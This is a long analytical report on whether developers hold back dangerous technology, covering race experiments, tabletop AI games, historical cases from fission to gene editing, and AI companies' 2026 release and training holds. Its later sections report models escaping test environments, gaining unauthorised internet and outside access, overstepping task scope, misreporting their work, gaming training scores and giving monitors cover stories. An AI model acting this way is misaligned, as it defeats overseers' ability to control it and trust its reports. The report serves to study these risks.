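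The state of the race did seem to matter. Across 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by roughly 1.8 in the fullest statistical model. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later. The researchers chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm these patterns.

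The evidence is weakest for the effect in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to play unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By the same coefficients, a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival was slightly more likely to play unsafe again when further ahead. The results give only weak support to the theory that laggards race while leaders relax, as in the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues.

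The link between rivals' moves is more useful for understanding the release decision. If it holds up, one company's early release would make the next company's more likely, even if nobody's view of the danger changed. A careful first move might also spread, since players were more likely to switch to safe play after their rival had played safe.

The game is nonetheless a poor model of a race towards a system that would dominate everyone, because a setback hurts only the winner, while the loser keeps all the money earned along the way. The risk works like Tan's private liability, not like the shared ruin that cancels out of his comparison. The chip games do have a shared loss, but they have no race to win. None of these experiments therefore tests Tan's central claim, that a shared catastrophe stops deterring people once they expect a rival to go first.

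### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and extended it to races with three, four and five players. They compared the AI models' play with the human results and with an evolutionary model in which the most successful strategy depends on the maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, that strategy is to always play unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the rival.

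The language models played differently from one another. Even two that made unsafe moves about equally often overall could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. Adding players had no single consistent effect, and some of the comparison between group sizes is hard to interpret because adding players also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 4/N − 1 per round, where N is the number of players. That is 1 with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five, so safety stops being profitable from round to round once there are four players. If everyone plays unsafe, each earns 4/N, which is always positive.

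Before interpreting the play, Pham and colleagues used 41 short questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs to check whether the models understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate the value of a move. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the labels for a model's answers could change its later moves, even though the game stayed the same.

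Choices that depend on the labels don't reveal a settled attitude to risk. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating a model's choice of "safe" as a measure of its general safety, or treating models as replacements for human participants. These results would apply directly to a release decision only if a developer let a model make the decision or relied heavily on its advice. In that case, the instability of the model's choices would itself be a danger.

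### Simulation games

Laboratory games reduce the decision to a few payoffs. Simulation games include governments, companies and negotiations, but the people running them have to judge what happens.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about AI races, players act for states such as the United States and China and for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators have published lessons from 43 games played over four years, totaling almost 200 hours. Because the lessons come from the facilitators' analysis of their own experience, they are useful for finding strategies and misunderstandings that a simple model leaves out, but much weaker as evidence of how often a real company would cut safety work or release early. The facilitators also influence the games, since they present the situation and respond to what the players do.

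The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise that shows more clearly how much depends on the starting roles. One person who played it twice described very different results. In the first game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, which wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance through AI. The AIs won easily, and the player thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

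Two games can't settle the question, but they suggest that restraint by one participant may depend less on its sincerity than on its power over the others. They provide little evidence about whether anyone would choose restraint, because the scenario made one government cautious from the start. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, so the results also reflect what people interested in AI risk already believe about companies and governments.

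Another player wished that the exercise could respond faithfully to players' more creative strategies without depending on the quick decisions of the person running it. This matters a great deal for a release decision, because someone in a tabletop game has to make up the facts a developer most needs to know, such as whether an AI escapes, whether a test detects deception and whether a rival is really six months behind. The player in charge of the AI may also draw its goals at random from a set that includes hostile and friendly ones, so a run of bad outcomes could come from the mix of goals the designers chose.

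Players also know that they will go home afterwards. Someone playing a chief executive can release a dangerous system to see what happens, or refuse because refusing looks responsible to the other players. Either way, the player doesn't expect to live under the system and has no investors to answer to or career's work to give up.

The policy institute RAND has run similar exercises for a different decision-maker. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants respond to an AI crisis and recommend a course of action to the US president. RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in the same format, with participants playing the senior officials of the National Security Council. Such a committee might well have to consider a developer's choice, particularly if the government learned of a dangerous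 system before its release. But in these exercises the crisis has already happened, and the committee discusses options prepared by simulated staff. The exercises are therefore more useful for studying how a government would react to a developer's decision than how the developer would make it.

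## Case histories: restraint and haste with earlier technologies

Several times, scientists have had to decide whether to publish, test or use something they or their colleagues feared. They had real careers to consider, and in two of the best-documented cases a real war, unlike players in a tabletop exercise.

### Fission research, 1939

In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Szilard had patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists share dangerous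 results only among themselves.

Szilard's colleagues knew the same physics but drew other conclusions. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst.

Only two groups were doing the key experiment, one at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, so an agreement between them might have been enough for a while. But Fermi and the French physicists believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

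Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he said he had told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, which survives in their correspondence, is much weaker. Szilard wrote that physicists in New York had reached no definite conclusions and that he would cable if they did. He called the letter "merely a precaution". Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

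By then the Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled Paris a definite plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite doubting that secrecy could work.

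The French replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. The service's release of 16 March had mistakenly treated the French result as confirmation of an earlier American finding, which concerned a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Weart gives other reasons for the refusal. The French expected somebody to break the pact and take the credit, and with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would have to cover every laboratory able to take up the work.

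On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Secrecy came later, and gradually. Laboratories in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing when war broke out in September. In the United States, Szilard withheld a paper of his own and tried to persuade colleagues one at a time. In 1940 he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked too. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course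 of the war. In June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists had innocently published a step towards plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him all papers on fission. His committee, in which the government had no part, held back the sensitive ones and promised their authors eventual publication with the original dates.

The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, is a little misleading about this. It lists Fermi among the physicists who pushed for restrictions and says that Joliot refused. Joliot did refuse, but Fermi had opposed secrecy from the first day, and Szilard's side had sent Paris one vague letter and then nothing for eight weeks.

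The censorship of 1940 also restricted only publication. Work on the bomb sped up, hidden from Germany. An AI developer that withholds a model from the public while using it to build the next one would be doing something similar.

### The Trinity test, 1945

A fission bomb briefly gets hot enough for light nuclei to fuse and release energy. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a bomb might start such a reaction in the air, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but the date of the Berkeley meeting makes 1942 more likely.

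The only other country they thought could build a bomb soon was Germany. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, told him of a similar danger, and by Speer's account Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany did not build a bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, though people sometimes say this fear was the reason.

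Compton and Oppenheimer decided to carry on while others worked out the risk of a nuclear reaction spreading through the air. Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot electrons radiate energy, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculation and said he never believed in the danger. Teller then worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, using assumptions chosen to make a spreading reaction more likely, and they still found that the air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

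Their well-known report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, so the decision must have rested on earlier versions of the argument. The three physicists still acknowledged a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted more research. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but in the 1970s he called it "simply impossible".

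The best-known part of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project unless the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe called this nonsense and thought she had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations from the interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of an interview there was. Her account is the least reliable part of the story, and too weak to show that the Manhattan Project used the figure as a risk limit.

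Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. If Compton meant it, he thought ruin far worse than defeat, and in the models of racing that preference makes a developer hold back. But his preference was never tested, because the physicists concluded that the danger wasn't real.

The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The people responsible had investigated that danger beforehand and stopped believing in it, although popular accounts describe the test as a gamble with the planet. We can therefore learn little from their decision about what a developer would do if it had checked and still believed its AI would dominate its creators. The review itself is more worrying, because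 the physicists were checking their own project in secret, in what they took to be a race, and no outsider could have told them they were wrong.

### One scientist leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project from Britain because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. In an essay reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*, he describes his shock in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. An article in The New York Review of Books reports him saying that this remark was not why he left. He asked to leave after hearing that American intelligence officers, who reached Strasbourg in late 1944, had found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A US government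 history, OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

According to Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Germany had in practice given up as early as 1942, so the project spent more than two years racing a rival that had dropped out. In the worked example on rivals, a developer that learns its rival won't release should weigh the danger of its own system in full. One person at Los Alamos did something like that.

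Rotblat asked the others why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and that debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most scientists on the project were content to let other people decide how to use their work. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago asked the government not to use the bomb on civilians, but by then the scientists no longer controlled the decision, and the government went ahead.

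This is one man's account, written forty years later, and Rotblat admitted that he might behave the same way again in a similar war. But it suggests that people can sincerely start a project because of a rival and then continue it for largely different reasons.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into a bacterium, but they didn't know whether this was dangerous. They worried mainly that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might carry tumour-virus genes or antibiotic-resistance genes out of the laboratory. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed an experiment with tumour-virus genes after a colleague objected.

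Dozens of laboratories could soon have done such work, because the method was fairly cheap and spreading quickly. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and stood to gain most from using it.

The moratorium letter covered only two kinds of experiment, and the Asilomar conference ended the pause, though people often remember the moratorium as a ban on genetic engineering that the conference imposed. Some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. Lawyers had warned them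 on the conference's last evening that they might be liable for accidents, which helped to focus their attention.

No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause delayed most biologists by less than a year. It also came just before the field attracted commercial money. Stanford applied for a patent on the Boyer–Cohen method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Berg later doubted that the same approach would work in a field full of commercial interests, because the scientists at Asilomar had mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely.

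### Bird flu, 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin found changes that let versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The researchers hoped to help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared an accident or somebody copying the method.

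Only a few dozen laboratories had the skills and facilities for such work. After a US advisory board asked the two teams to leave key details out of their papers, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. The pause lasted about a year. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full in the spring and summer of 2012.

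Fouchier later explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had survived, although early news reports had given the impression that the airborne virus killed ferrets. The pause delayed only the next experiments, because it began after both teams had made their viruses, and the researchers ended it themselves in January 2013. The US government went further in 2014 and stopped new funding for some research of this type for three years.

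### Gene-edited children, 2018

By 2018 many laboratories could edit the genes of a human embryo. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, since the tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place and any error could pass to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to go ahead before the procedure was known to be safe and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines also forbade it.

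He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The medical benefit was small, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm. Twin girls were born in 2018, and their births became public that November. Their edits didn't match the natural mutation he had meant to imitate.

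Several scientists abroad knew of He Jiankui's plans, although he is usually described as a lone rogue working in secret. Some advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm in time. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made such work a crime. The case is a clear example of one actor deciding for everyone, since nearly all other scientists had followed the consensus against such work and this did not protect the twins.

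### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could act | Could others see it? | Private gain | How likely harm seemed | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups at first, many soon after | Only on publication | Credit and research money | Most experts thought a bomb remote | No |
| Trinity, 1945 | One project, plus a rival that had dropped out | No | Victory, and the end of years of work | Ignition: practically nil | Not if the air ignited |
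| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly, through grants and papers | Credit; large profits still to come | Unknown | Not if a harmful microbe spread |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen laboratories | Mostly, through funders and papers | Credit and research money | Experts disagreed | Not if the virus escaped |
| Edited embryos, 2018 | Many laboratories and clinics | Not before the announcement | Fame | Likely enough for most to abstain | No |

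Scientists did not show more restraint when the danger was greater. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 over a hazard that turned out to be largely imaginary, while physicists in 1939 published the key facts about a weapon that would destroy two cities. The number of actors doesn't explain much either, since dozens of laboratories agreed to the 1974 pause, while only two were involved in 1939 and they failed to agree to withhold their results.

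Restraint was easier when scientists lost little by it. In 1974 and 2012, they gave up some months of certain experiments and could expect to resume with their reputations intact. In 1940, Breit promised to preserve the original dates of withheld papers, so physicists could keep the credit without publishing. Szilard had even suggested extra pay for young physicists who withheld their work. An AI developer would find similar protection harder to arrange, because a record of who was first would not stop its customers from buying from a rival while it held back.

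Restraint was also easier when someone could stop the others. Journal editors in 1940 and public funders in the 1970s could obstruct almost anyone in the field by refusing papers or withholding grants. He Jiankui didn't need their approval, and he was punished only after the children were born. A private company training a model with its own money is in a position more like his than Berg's.

Joliot's refusal shows how much restraint can depend on what people believe about rivals. He refused partly because a mistaken news report made it seem that the secret was already out. Breit had an easier task a year later, when the German advance had changed American minds and the secret was to be kept from enemies.

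### Profitable technologies that people held back

Five famous cases are a small sample. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considered a much wider range in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she argued against the assumption that people always build whatever is profitable. Her examples of technologies people have held back from include human cloning, genetic modification of people and crops, nuclear power, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and medical trials that ethics rules forbid. Several of these would be worth a great deal, and many countries avoided some of them without signing any treaty. She thinks people who call an AI slowdown impossible have overlooked how often societies slow technologies down.

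She is right that profit alone doesn't make a technology inevitable, but few of her examples would have given anyone a lasting advantage over rivals. A country that allows human cloning gains no power over one that forbids it, and a country without nuclear power can burn gas. Her strongest example is the genetic enhancement of humans, which might make a country more competitive, but only decades later, once the children had grown up. In terms of the race models, coming second does little harm in most of these cases, so the developer decides almost as if it had no rival.

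Weapons are a better test, and their record is mixed. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many states joined a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made. States do sometimes give up an advantage, though it probably matters that neither Sweden nor South Africa was racing a rival for permanent supremacy. A developer that expects superintelligence to settle who rules the world would give up more by holding back than either country did.

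### The cases nobody can study

Successful restraint is hard to find in the archives. Weart notes that any attempt to keep a secret is hard to observe, and he could reconstruct the one he studied only because the participants left papers and gave interviews. Los Alamos security officers told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. If he had kept to that story, the records would show that he left for family reasons. Other scientists may have dropped dangerous ideas without telling anyone, so the record probably makes researchers look hastier than they were.

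Survivorship bias also makes haste look safer than it was. Suppose that humans had taken ten independent gambles, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. They would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and any historian alive afterwards would find ten gambles that turned out well, just as if the risk had been zero. We therefore can't judge whether the physicists' reasoning was sound from the fact that the world survived Trinity. We have to check the physics, and later calculations supported their reasoning.

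## The record: models that AI developers delayed, limited or withheld

AI companies have held back models they considered dangerous since 2019, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times within a few months. These companies resemble the developer in this question more closely than Berg or Breit did, because they sell what they build and have rivals that could take their customers. But neither has said it expected any of these models to dominate humans.

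### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote more fluently than earlier ones, and declined to publish it in full. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published a much smaller version straight away and larger ones in May and August, watched for abuse between releases, and published the full model in November. OpenAI described this staged release as an experiment.

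In August, while OpenAI was still withholding its model, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its model for almost nine months, but the public had access to one of that size after only about six. When OpenAI released its own, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

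OpenAI had no language model on sale in 2019, so it lost little income by delaying GPT-2, and we can learn little from its patience about a company whose income depends on the next release. That is a better reason to discount the case than the one people often give, that GPT-2 was a false alarm because far stronger models have become ordinary products. That criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 how people would use the model.

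### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. Attackers can use such bugs to break into computers. Anthropic gave a preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and released a version to the public several months later.

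The hold began before the announcement. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post sceptical of Anthropic's motives, quotes the remark and points out that it came months later.

A delay like this gives companies time to fix flaws in their software. If a company fixes a flaw in April, an attacker with an equally good model can't exploit it in June, so the benefit lasts after the delay ends. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a system that would dominate humans, because people can't fix their own vulnerability to being outwitted the way they can fix software.

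### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with some abilities locked. In a post that month, *Path to Astra*, the company said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety policy. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

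Limiting one function, such as the ability to attack networks, costs a company less than withholding the whole model, because most customers don't want that function. This works if the danger comes from a skill that the developer can separate from the model's other skills. A system able to dominate humans would probably get that ability from its general intelligence, which is also what customers would be paying for.

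OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but it called off the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) wrote that the model had regressed on tests of both. It sometimes went beyond its original task without clear permission, and it did not always describe its actions accurately.

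Jain describes a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI wants a model that stays within scope but doesn't give up when it meets difficulties. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, which customers value, but it tended to overstep, so the company held off on releasing it. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, so the delay didn't leave it without a product.

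News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had abandoned the model or postponed it. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called it a delay. OpenAI seems to agree. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the company's 18 November statement said that developers had needed more time to bring the model up to its standards. An engineer who expects to correct a fault in the next version has a much easier decision than one who thinks nobody ever will.

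### Pauses in training

Both companies also stopped or postponed training, which delays a model before there is anything to release.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model got out of its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Also in August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

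OpenAI paused again on 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had resumed. The company now keeps its frontier training environments off the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

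OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It described the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

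Anthropic's autumn delay was different because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company would use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft.

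Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was increasing the number to well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continue, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it can detect and prevent misuse more reliably. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a pause in releasing new advanced models, which makes it sound broader than it is. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay.

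| Start | Model | What the developer withheld | Stated reason | How long | What ended the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | The full version | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Almost 9 months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| February 2026 | Claude Mythos | Public access | Skill at finding software flaws | About 4 months | Anthropic released a version to the public |
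| August 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Training for deployment | A model got out of its test environment | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | "Critical" cyber capability | Since launch | No end known by late November |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | Training and internal use | A research model gained internet access | 11 days | OpenAI tested and repaired its defences |
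| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Overstepping its authority, misreporting its work | At least 2 months | No release known by late November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | Higher standards of alignment and security | At least 6 weeks | Restart planned for January |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Some Anthropic frontier models | General release | Detection of misuse not yet good enough | No fixed date | Anthropic wants better detection first |

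The companies withheld GPT-2, Mythos and Astra's cyber functions because of what people might do with them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training because its models had done things nobody had authorised. Such unauthorised actions are closer to domination than human misuse is, since a system that ignores small limits might ignore large ones. But a model that continues a task without permission is still very different from one that humans could never overrule.

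Whenever one of these holds has ended, the company has gone ahead. The holds may still have been sincere, since a hold needs to last only as long as the problem behind it. But a developer that expected its system to dominate humans, and saw no way to correct this, would have to hold it back indefinitely, and none of these companies has yet had to show that it would do so.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

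*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, suggests that some staff already think they are close to that harder case. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, said that both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe their employers can release these models safely.

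According to these sources, the companies have found the models hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models get around safety limits when this earns a higher score in training. Researchers used to watch for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models reportedly write less of it, or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

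Some of the staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about whether to keep the best models for internal use or sell their abilities only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. The headline, which calls the models "too powerful to ever release", is therefore stronger than the views of some of the people behind the story.

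Mills also writes that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. By that account, neither company has a superintelligence, and the staff have not yet faced the decision of whether to release one. They already doubt whether their employers can control something weaker, which gives little reassurance about controlling a superintelligence.

Neither company denied the report in the replies Axios printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay to pretraining and said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Some staff had told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety. IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes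 that the report names none of these employees and includes no answer from executives to that charge.

The two dozen unnamed people may be well informed about the tests, but their accounts don't show how common their view is. Some work outside the two companies, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Inc. Russia adds that nobody can assess the danger independently while the companies keep the models' characteristics secret.

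But some public evidence supports the sources' account. OpenAI itself said that GPT-6.1 Astra did not report its work accurately enough. METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. So the sources probably didn't invent the problem, though they may have overestimated how many colleagues share their conclusion.

### Why internal use is not containment

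Keeping the best models inside the company, which looks like the cautious option in that debate, can still put others at risk. In July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. No customer had access to these models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

A developer that considers the risks only when deciding whether to release a system may therefore be acting too late. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Someone could also steal a model's weights and then decide whether to release them. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

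A withheld model can also speed up work on its successor. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI.

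Under a new rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Safety and security work is exempt and can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work.

A deceptive model could do the most damage in safety research, because it would be helping to design the methods that people use to check it and its successors. A two-week wait would do little to prevent that. The exemption makes sense only if Anthropic can already trust the model to some extent, or can check its work without relying on it.

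The rewards of internal use also make it hard to give up. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Cade's dilemma of 1966 applies fairly well to these companies. If they lock a model away completely, they lose most of its value, so they have a strong reason to use it.

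### How long one company's restraint lasts

Withholding a model to prevent misuse protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable one. That took six months for GPT-2. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are seldom more than "a few months" apart, and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models.

If a lead of "a few months" means three months, OpenAI's September pause used up about an eighth of it and Anthropic's six weeks use up nearly half. Anthropic held Mythos for four months, which is longer than the whole lead. Amodei thought this hold had used up only part of Anthropic's lead, so either Anthropic was unusually far ahead or he understated the loss.

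Open-weight models matter more, because nobody can recall them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Amodei's estimate for Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, is at least twice that. The two estimates are a year apart and measure different things. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that Chinese companies have fallen behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Amodei also has a motive to describe American leads as short, since a short lead makes his own delay look like a greater sacrifice.

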